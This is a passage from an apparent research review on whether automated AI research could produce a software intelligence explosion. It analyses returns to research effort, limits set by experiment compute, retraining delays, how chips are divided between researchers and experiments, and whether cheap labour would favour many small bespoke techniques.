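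Tadepalli cites staff growth of about 2.4× a year at leading AI companies since late 2022, compared with 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector. To show how much these choices matter, the table combines each rate with different estimates of yearly software progress by dividing the logarithms of the growth factors.

| Software progress per year | r, using staff at leading companies | r, using staff across the sector |
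|---|---|---|
| 1.09× (only gains that do not depend on scale) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2.1× (Gundlach's total for pretraining) | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 3× (the older standard estimate) | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 10× (Ho's guess for all abilities) | 2.7 | 11 |

Some of these pairings are poor matches because the growth rates come from different years. Still, a forecaster could defend an r above or below 1 using only published numbers. The evidence leans towards values above 1 but is much too weak to rule out values below 1.

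### Tasks that machines cannot speed up

So far AI has been doing all the research. While people still do some of it, their tasks can hold up the rest.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats research as a large number of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. Every task is necessary, and extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input caps total output.

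In this model, the short-run benefit of slightly better machines depends on their share of research spending. If machines account for 30% of the budget, a 1% improvement in what they can do speeds up progress by 0.3%. That share shrinks as the machines improve, because they finish their tasks for less money and the laboratory spends the savings on people.

For example, suppose machines can do half the tasks, at first for the same cost as people, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Jones's formula then gives these results:

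| Machine output per dollar, compared with people | Speed of progress | Machines' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 50% |
| 10× | 2.3× | 24% |
| 100× | 3.3× | 9% |
| 1,000× | 3.8× | 3% |
| Unlimited | 4× | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement more than doubles the speed of progress, while the third adds only 14%. Amdahl's law is the strictest case, in which no task can make up for another. It gives a maximum speedup of 2× when machines do half the work.

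Increasing the range of tasks that machines can do raises the maximum gain, which would be 100× in this example if they could do 90% of the tasks. A model that becomes excellent at programming may therefore help research less than one that becomes adequate at a task people still have to do.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli puts a task model of this kind inside the feedback loop to correct a weakness of the simple version, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

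In this model, AI progress feeds back into research through capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (the amount of research work that a unit of inference compute does on those tasks). Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task.

Efficiency cannot replace capability, because people limit how fast research can go. Even with unlimited automated labour, research output cannot exceed

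human research labour ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times what the people could do alone when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times when it can do 90%, and 130,000 times when it can do 99%. Progress can keep accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking.

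Greater capability cannot replace efficiency, because total output cannot exceed the combined labour of the people and the automated researchers. Suppose a company has enough chips to run automated researchers that do as much work as its human staff. Its research output can at most double, even if AI learns to do 95% of the tasks, because the same automated workforce has to cover more of them. In this model, greater efficiency increases the AI workforce, much as population growth increases the human one.

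A software intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both counts, and the lower one sets the pace. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff:

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both numbers are continuous rates, equal to about 2.5× and 2.4× a year. The first is a weighted average of the four estimates mentioned earlier. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running a model, measured here at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The 95% interval for the result is 0.45 to 2.52.

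Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The calculation is

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

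The 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth came from software, and the rest from larger training runs. The 1.31 describes how working hours divide between short and long tasks, and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the hours that people still work. The 0.39 is 1 − σ, and the 0.86 is again the growth of research staff. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22.

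The capability figure is less well supported than the efficiency figure. The 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours, so it is weak evidence about projects that take months. No direct estimate of σ exists, and the value of 0.61 comes from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy. The method also assumes that a task's length is the only obstacle to automating it. The researchers Owen interviewed described planning as vital but quick. If AI can't do a short task like that well, the method will count only a few hours as not automated, even though the rest of the work may depend on them.

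Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input to allow for the uncertainty. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the data cannot support a precise probability.

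The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the efficiency growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%.

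The model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute for experiments or training, which could be a serious constraint. When Tadepalli adds experiment compute to the growth of research inputs, as a high-end assumption, that growth rises from 0.86 to 1.15, which would lower the central estimate of efficiency returns to 0.8. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count that only as greater efficiency on one task. The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it cannot describe research after full automation.

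### How strong the loop is now

The condition r > 1 assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. While people still do much of the work, the effect is smaller, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure it. They use elasticities, which show the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without further growth in staff or compute if

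r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities) × (elasticity of AI capabilities to software efficiency) > 1

One estimate puts r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs, at about 1, because both grew roughly threefold a year. The same analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index for capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by how scores rise with training compute, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For AI-driven progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

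The observed effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Even if those 16 points produced the whole gain, productivity doubled every 8 points, or rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers' labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort must have risen by less.

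Their conclusion that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself depends heavily on r. With the same inputs and a fourfold gain, the loop would sustain itself if software were improving by about 7× a year instead of 3×, and Ho's best guess is 10×. The effect of each point may also be growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If better AI also brings in money for more chips and data, this feedback would add to the effect of software alone.

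An acceleration could also be temporary. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one part of a system, the resources needed to run the rest limit the overall gain. Some methods, such as faster kernels, can also yield only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of resources to test. They call the likely result a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI begins to improve the other parts too.

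AI systems could speed up their own development with only the abilities that help with AI research. Software efficiency could keep accelerating while AI's usefulness in medicine or law improved at its old pace, because those fields need data that better algorithms do not supply. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to appear first in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check.

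## How far experiment compute limits automated research

Automated researchers could produce far more ideas than people do, but most ideas in machine learning need testing, which takes chips and time. The standard test for the language model SmolLM3 occupied eight chips for a day and a half. A company with 80 chips for such tests can run ten at once, however many researchers it has. A larger workforce can choose those ten tests more carefully, write their code faster and learn more from the results. How much this speeds up progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

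### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs that only partly replace each other with a CES formula (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). With equal weights on the inputs, it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, all measured relative to today. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however many researchers a company adds.

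Suppose ρ is −0.2 and labour grows thirtyfold. Since 30^(−0.2) is about 0.51, the bracket comes to about 0.75, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace 4.1 times today's. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 30× the labour | Pace with 900× the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5× | 30× | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 4.7× | 17× | 1,024× |
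| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2× | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.9× | 3.75× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.9× | 2.0× | 2× |

A thirtyfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results for most of these values, so we may learn little about the ceiling from the early effects of automation.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so the debate began with figures from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes an argument based on an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour would make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to about 100.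 Economic models of AI automation mostly imply ceilings at the low end of that range. Tadepalli cites elasticities of 0.5 to 0.67 between tasks, which would give ceilings of 2 to 4 if they also applied to labour and experiments.

The equal weights in the formula are also an assumption. If companies divide their spending to get the most progress, each input's weight should match its present share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving labour a weight of one third and compute two thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6 times today's pace, and lowers the pace with 900 times the labour from 10 to 4.2 times today's.

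### Evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. The elasticity is the percentage by which research compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for parts of 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so if experiments can easily replace people, the companies should have bought much more research compute per employee.

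Headcounts came from a business database, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The regression controlled for lasting differences between the companies.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58. A value well above 1 means that labour could easily replace compute, so compute would not put a ceiling on progress. But larger models may need larger tests, in which case the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's biggest training run. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted their model for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean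 that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, while research compute per employee rises a hundredfold. Companies have responded strongly to the lower price, and the elasticity is log 100 ÷ log 10 = 2. Now suppose the largest training run has also grown a thousandfold. An experiment as large as that run costs 100 times as much relative to wages as its earlier equivalent did, and the research compute per employee is enough for only a tenth as many. Companies have cut experiments per employee by much less than the price rose, so the elasticity is log 10 ÷ log 100 = 0.5. In both versions, spending on compute has grown tenfold relative to spending on wages. The disagreement is over whether companies spent more because compute became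 cheaper or because they needed experiments that had become more expensive.

This elasticity determines whether research can accelerate on fixed hardware. If it is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the previous section. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If it is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

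The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu lacked research compute figures for each company and year, so they assumed that research compute always equalled one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although it is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The ratio is also not well known. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and 90% into experiments.

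The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, it drops from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

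### What researchers expected

People who run these experiments may have a better sense of how much extra labour would help. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

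Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of work was already waiting for compute. The table compares their estimates for overall progress with the gains they expected from three ways of using experiments better. Those gains apply to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Usual progress, and time needed with 900× the labour | Implied speed-up | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
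|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 30 years in 10 | 1.5×; 3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than from no bugs | More than from no bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10×; 2.5–3.3× | 2–5× | 2–5× | Very large |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3×; 5–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

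Forethought summarises the researchers' estimates as 2 to 20 times the usual pace. In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives speed-ups in that range when ρ is between about −1 and −0.07. The comparison is loose, because compute kept growing in the interview scenario, but it shows that the researchers' views spanned most of the range in dispute. Researcher 4 expected a large early gain to fade over ten years, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to increase.

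More research labour might get more out of the same compute in several ways. It could prevent bugs that waste compute, whether in code or in reasoning, such as running an experiment that answers the wrong question. Researchers who never tired could watch every run and stop the unpromising ones early. Small experiments would benefit most, since writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large runs would gain less from bug-free code, because teams already test them at small scale beforehand. Some work needs little compute, including prompting, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and building tools around a model.

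Others doubted that planning could improve much. One said that people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. The sample of five people is very small. The interviewers found them through professional contacts and think they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson argues that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one than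 if they all matched its median employee.

Estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories may take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They would also need only one way around the compute limit, such as learning from small tests, improving data or building better tools, and could concentrate on whichever used the least compute.

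The most direct reply is that K should measure how many experiments the available chips can run, which rises as software improves. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. Research labor and K then both grow during a software intelligence explosion, while the original objection was based on a fixed K.

Better choice of experiments has a similar effect. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it with eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. An AI model planned the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, ran the experiments on one H100 chip, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

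The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the CES formula, greater efficiency works like extra experiment compute. With ρ at −0.2 and 900 times the labour, a 2.3-fold improvement raises the pace from about 10 to about 20 times today's. Reaching that pace by adding labour alone would take about 86,000 times the original workforce.

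Models can get some of this benefit by thinking for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working through its plans between experiments, its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 1.38×, for 53% more total cost. The interval runs from 0.86× to 2.18×, so there may have been no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of experiments from a description and the results of earlier runs. The best predictions closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. More accurate predictions would let a researcher skip experiments whose results are already clear.

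Progress on these tasks was easier to measure than in much of the research at a leading company. The tasks fitted on one chip and usually took under ten minutes to score, and the researcher could see a reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The 0.54 also understates how the model would compare with the experts under equal conditions, because the experts had been able to see the scoring method.

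Extra compute does little for a researcher who plans experiments badly. In a test reported in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on H100 chips instead of less powerful A6000s. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its experiment design, not by compute. Compute should limit agents more as they get better at designing experiments, since they will have more good ones to run.

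Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, largely because lower values imply ceilings that seem implausibly low. Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This is more an intuition about the answer than independent evidence for it. Most of the interview estimates were below tenfold, although the interviewees were imagining copies of ordinary staff. Davidson also expects compute limits to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with 900 times the labour, progress is already three times as fast with ρ at 0 as with ρ at −0.2.

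Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson is very tentative about this figure and says the limit could take effect much sooner or much later than expected.

### Improvements that only large runs reveal

Reducing the compute needed for each experiment helps less if a useful test has to be close in size to the largest training run. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to test a given model, but a company also uses them to train a more capable final model. Chan and colleagues point out that experiments and the final run become more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier tests does not change. For example, a company with nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final run can run nine full-size tests, however good its algorithms are. It could instead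 run 900 tests that each use a hundredth of the compute.

Experiments on small models can miss improvements that only work on larger ones. A researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested it only on models that small could have rejected a method that later became standard.

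Davidson replies that if this argument were right, measured software progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not. During that time, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. But the transformer's growing advantage could have kept measured progress fast even if researchers were finding fewer new improvements. This possibility weakens the historical evidence for Davidson's reply.

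Researchers can also look for scale-dependent improvements without full-size tests, by training models at several small sizes and checking whether a method's advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM in this way, but modest changes to the fitted curves greatly altered their estimate of the gain at full scale. Small tests may be good enough to pick out promising methods while leaving their value at full scale very uncertain. They would not reveal a method that starts to work only above a certain size.

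Automated researchers might get better at this kind of extrapolation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if researchers can learn reliably from tests a thousandth of full size, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This is a one-time gain, and compute would still limit progress. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of the largest run. Chan and colleagues consider better extrapolation plausible and call the evidence on compute mixed. They say that if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible.

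### The time a training run takes

Training takes calendar time as well as compute. Suppose each generation of models needs 12 months of research followed by a three-month training run. If automation makes the research ten times as fast, a generation takes 4.2 months instead of 15, so overall progress is only 3.6 times as fast. Training then takes up three of the 4.2 months.

Better algorithms can shorten the training run. After software efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute and, if the work divides well across chips, in half the time. But it gives up the better model it could have trained instead.

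In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI research. In the central case, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because one doubling goes into halving the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but does not stop. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most, and in an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, software efficiency has to double twice.

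That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which full automation arrives while software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model, a point real systems would never reach.

| Efficiency doublings before research is twice as fast | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
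|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If each training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or companies find large gains that need no new run. Such gains could come from better tools, fine-tuning or ways of running the same model more cheaply. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would slow progress, and say it is unclear how far these workarounds could go.

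Experiments cause a similar delay when each one depends on the last. Twenty week-long tests take twenty weeks if the result of each determines the design of the next. More chips would let a company try several versions of each test at once, but the later results would arrive sooner only if the extra chips also made each test run faster. Jaffe and Sherburn's result applies to this kind of sequential work, because their researchers had one chip and ran one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that saving sequential compute is not interchangeable with saving compute spread across many chips.

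### Dividing chips between researchers and experiments

The calculations so far have mostly treated labour and experiment compute as separate supplies. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, and the interviewees could assume that the AI researchers had their own chips. A real company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments, so adding researchers can leave less compute for testing their ideas.

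Suppose a company's research chips could run automated researchers equal to 9,000 times its human staff if they did nothing else. With ρ at −0.2, equal weights and the rest of the chips running experiments, the CES formula gives these results:

| Share of chips running researchers | Labour | Experiment compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90× | 0.99× | 5.8× |
| 10% | 900× | 0.90× | 9.4× |
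| 18% | 1,620× | 0.82× | 9.7× |
| 50% | 4,500× | 0.50× | 7.6× |
| 90% | 8,100× | 0.10× | 1.9× |

In this example, progress is fastest when about 18% of compute goes to running AI researchers. Above that share, adding researchers slows progress because their ideas contribute less than the experiments they displace.

Running AI researchers can be a substantial share of the cost when the experiments are small. An attempt by Opus 5.5 at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the monitoring systems. The full 40 hours of chip time would cost $100 at their rate, so most of the money probably went on running the agents. In large training experiments, chip time would account for more of the cost.

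Companies appear to have started by using very little of their research compute for agents. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much companies spend on inference for research, so it is impossible to say how close any company is to the best division of its compute.

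Reducing the compute needed to run the AI researchers would help only up to a point. If software improvements cut that compute tenfold in the example above, but experiments needed as much as before, the best share of compute to devote to the researchers would fall from 18% to 13%. The company would have about seven times as much research labour as before, but the pace of progress would rise only from 9.7 to 14 times today's.

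## Whether research would shift to many small, bespoke techniques

Automated researchers would make research labour cheap while chips stayed scarce. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to another, firms look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. In AI research, it would mean using cheap labour to find techniques that need less compute.

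A company develops a general method once, but it has to repeat the work for every chip, model or dataset that needs a bespoke technique. Cheap labour removes much of that disadvantage. The change in prices does not automatically favour bespoke techniques, however, because general methods save compute too.

### Work that would become worth doing

Suppose a company uses the same kernel on all its chips, and a specialist could spend a week making it 5% faster on one type of chip. At $150 an hour, the rate METR (2026) used to value engineers' time, the week costs $6,000. The improvement pays for itself only if the company spends at least $120,000 running that kernel on that chip. If an agent can do the same job for $100, the minimum falls to $2,000. The company could then afford a separate kernel for many more combinations of chip, model and text length.

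AI agents could also tune hyperparameters more finely. Developers usually choose one learning rate for a whole model, or a few for different kinds of parameters. Agents could search for the best learning rate for each layer, and repeat the search for every new model.

AI agents could also prepare data and training environments for narrow subjects. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of tasks with a way to score attempts. An agent might build one for a single branch of tax law, where demand would never have justified months of an expert's time. This work should stay useful longer than a kernel does, because a company can reuse the tasks to train later models.

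Bespoke work also suits a large workforce. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Two agents can write kernels for two different chips without waiting for each other. Developing a new theory of learning is harder to divide, because each step may depend on the last. Suddenly adding millions of average researchers would therefore shift research towards bespoke work more than adding a few brilliant ones would.

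*The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* predicts that cheap labour would encourage researchers to combine many components into one powerful system. Few groups attempt this now because it can take years of engineering. Such a system might contain hundreds of bespoke parts and still be useful for a wide range of tasks.

### The smallest gain worth finding

An example with invented numbers shows how far cheap labour might push research towards smaller gains. Suppose a company is about to spend $1 billion on a training run and can test a proposed change on a small model for $100 a run. Because training involves chance, the results of identical runs vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Assume also that a gain in the small model carries over fully to the large one.

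The company adopts a change only if the gain is at least twice its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have shifted the result. With n runs of the old version and n of the new one, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/n). A gain of g per cent therefore needs n = 2/g², or 4/g² runs in total, which cost $400/g². It saves $10 million × g on the large run, so it is worth pursuing if

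$10,000,000 × g > labour cost + $400/g²

| Labour cost per technique | Smallest worthwhile gain | Test runs needed | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.104% | 370 | $37,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.038% | 2,800 | $279,000 |
| Zero | 0.034% | 3,400 | $342,000 |

If research labour were free, the smallest gain worth pursuing would fall only to about a third of its original size. Smaller gains need many more tests, and testing soon costs more than the labour did. Even with free labour, cutting the cost of each test a thousandfold would lower this threshold only tenfold.

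The assumed test is also cheap. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid, the standard 300-GPU-hour test for SmolLM3 would cost about $750. The threshold would then fall by a little less than half, from 0.121% to 0.067%.

A larger training budget can do more than free labour to make small gains worth pursuing. If the training run cost $10 billion and labour still cost $1 million per technique, the smallest worthwhile gain would be 0.02%. Companies might therefore pursue smaller gains as their budgets grew, even if people still did all the research.

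Experiments can already cost more than the agents that run them. METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since the agents had continuous access to four groups of H100 chips and ran more tests than they needed.

Testing is much cheaper for changes that affect only speed. An engineer can time a new kernel without training a model if it does exactly the same arithmetic as the old one. Suppose such a test costs $1 and has noise of 0.05%. With labour at $1 million, the threshold is about 0.1%, as before, but with free labour it falls to 0.0016%. The shift towards very small gains should therefore go furthest in kernels and other work on speed, and much less far in data selection or network design, where testing a change requires training models.

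### Whether small gains add up

A lower threshold makes more techniques worth finding, but their total value depends on how many small gains exist for every large one. Suppose the number of possible gains larger than g is proportional to g^(−a). There would be about three times as many gains above 0.1% as above 1% if a is 0.5, and about 32 times as many if a is 1.5.

The table shows what happens when labour in the first example becomes free and the threshold falls from 0.104% to 0.034%. It assumes that the gains add up without overlapping.

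| a | Increase in number of worthwhile gains | Increase in total gain | Share of total from gains below 1%, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 1.03× | 13%, then 15% |
| 1 | 3.0× | 1.2× | 40%, then 50% |
| 1.5 | 5.3× | 1.8× | 72%, then 84% |

If a is 0.5, researchers would find 70% more techniques, but the additional ones would be so small that total progress would rise by less than 3%. If a is 1.5, small techniques already supply most of the progress, and cheap labour would add a good deal more.

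Nobody has measured *a* for leading companies. The two changes that dominated pretraining up to 2023 suggest that it is low. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, suggests that it is higher. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records by early 2026. The average record therefore reduced training time by about 4.4%. The best-known improvement, an optimizer called Muon, reduced it by 21%, or about 7% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

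The contest probably exaggerates the importance of small gains, because its target is fixed and the model is tiny. A method whose advantage grows with compute would have little chance to show it. Many of the records also came from techniques that people had already developed elsewhere.

Overlap between techniques, like that in Gundlach's combined tests, would reduce the benefit of a lower threshold further.

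### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against hand-built techniques is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more and more compute win in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a rival approach based on search or learning overtook them.

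In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. They lost to statistical methods that used much more computation. Sutton warns that built-in knowledge can also make a program more complicated and therefore less able to benefit from extra compute.

This argument depends on compute getting cheaper. Sutton says that if the available compute stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Hardware is fixed during a software intelligence explosion, so bespoke techniques should be more valuable then than they were in his examples. But general methods could also benefit as better software got more out of the same chips. As long as the largest training runs keep growing severalfold each year, techniques designed for this year's model may soon become useless.

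Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as an outsider to the subject, objects that the word "ultimately" in Sutton's conclusion gives no time scale. Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. Nielsen points out that it also used about 8,000 features to judge those positions, many based on expert knowledge. One feature, which concerned rooks placed behind pawns that could capture an enemy pawn, was critical in the second game of the match. He guesses that, on 1997 hardware, the modern approach of learning chess from only the rules would have lost badly to Deep Blue. Which approach would win after twenty years matters little for a five-year forecast.

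Much of the bespoke work that AI companies might automate also differs from Sutton's examples. A fast kernel lets a general method do more computation on the same chip, without building knowledge of language or chess into the model, so it helps the kind of approach Sutton favours. Separate learning rates for each layer are closer to the techniques he criticizes, because a different design might make them unnecessary.

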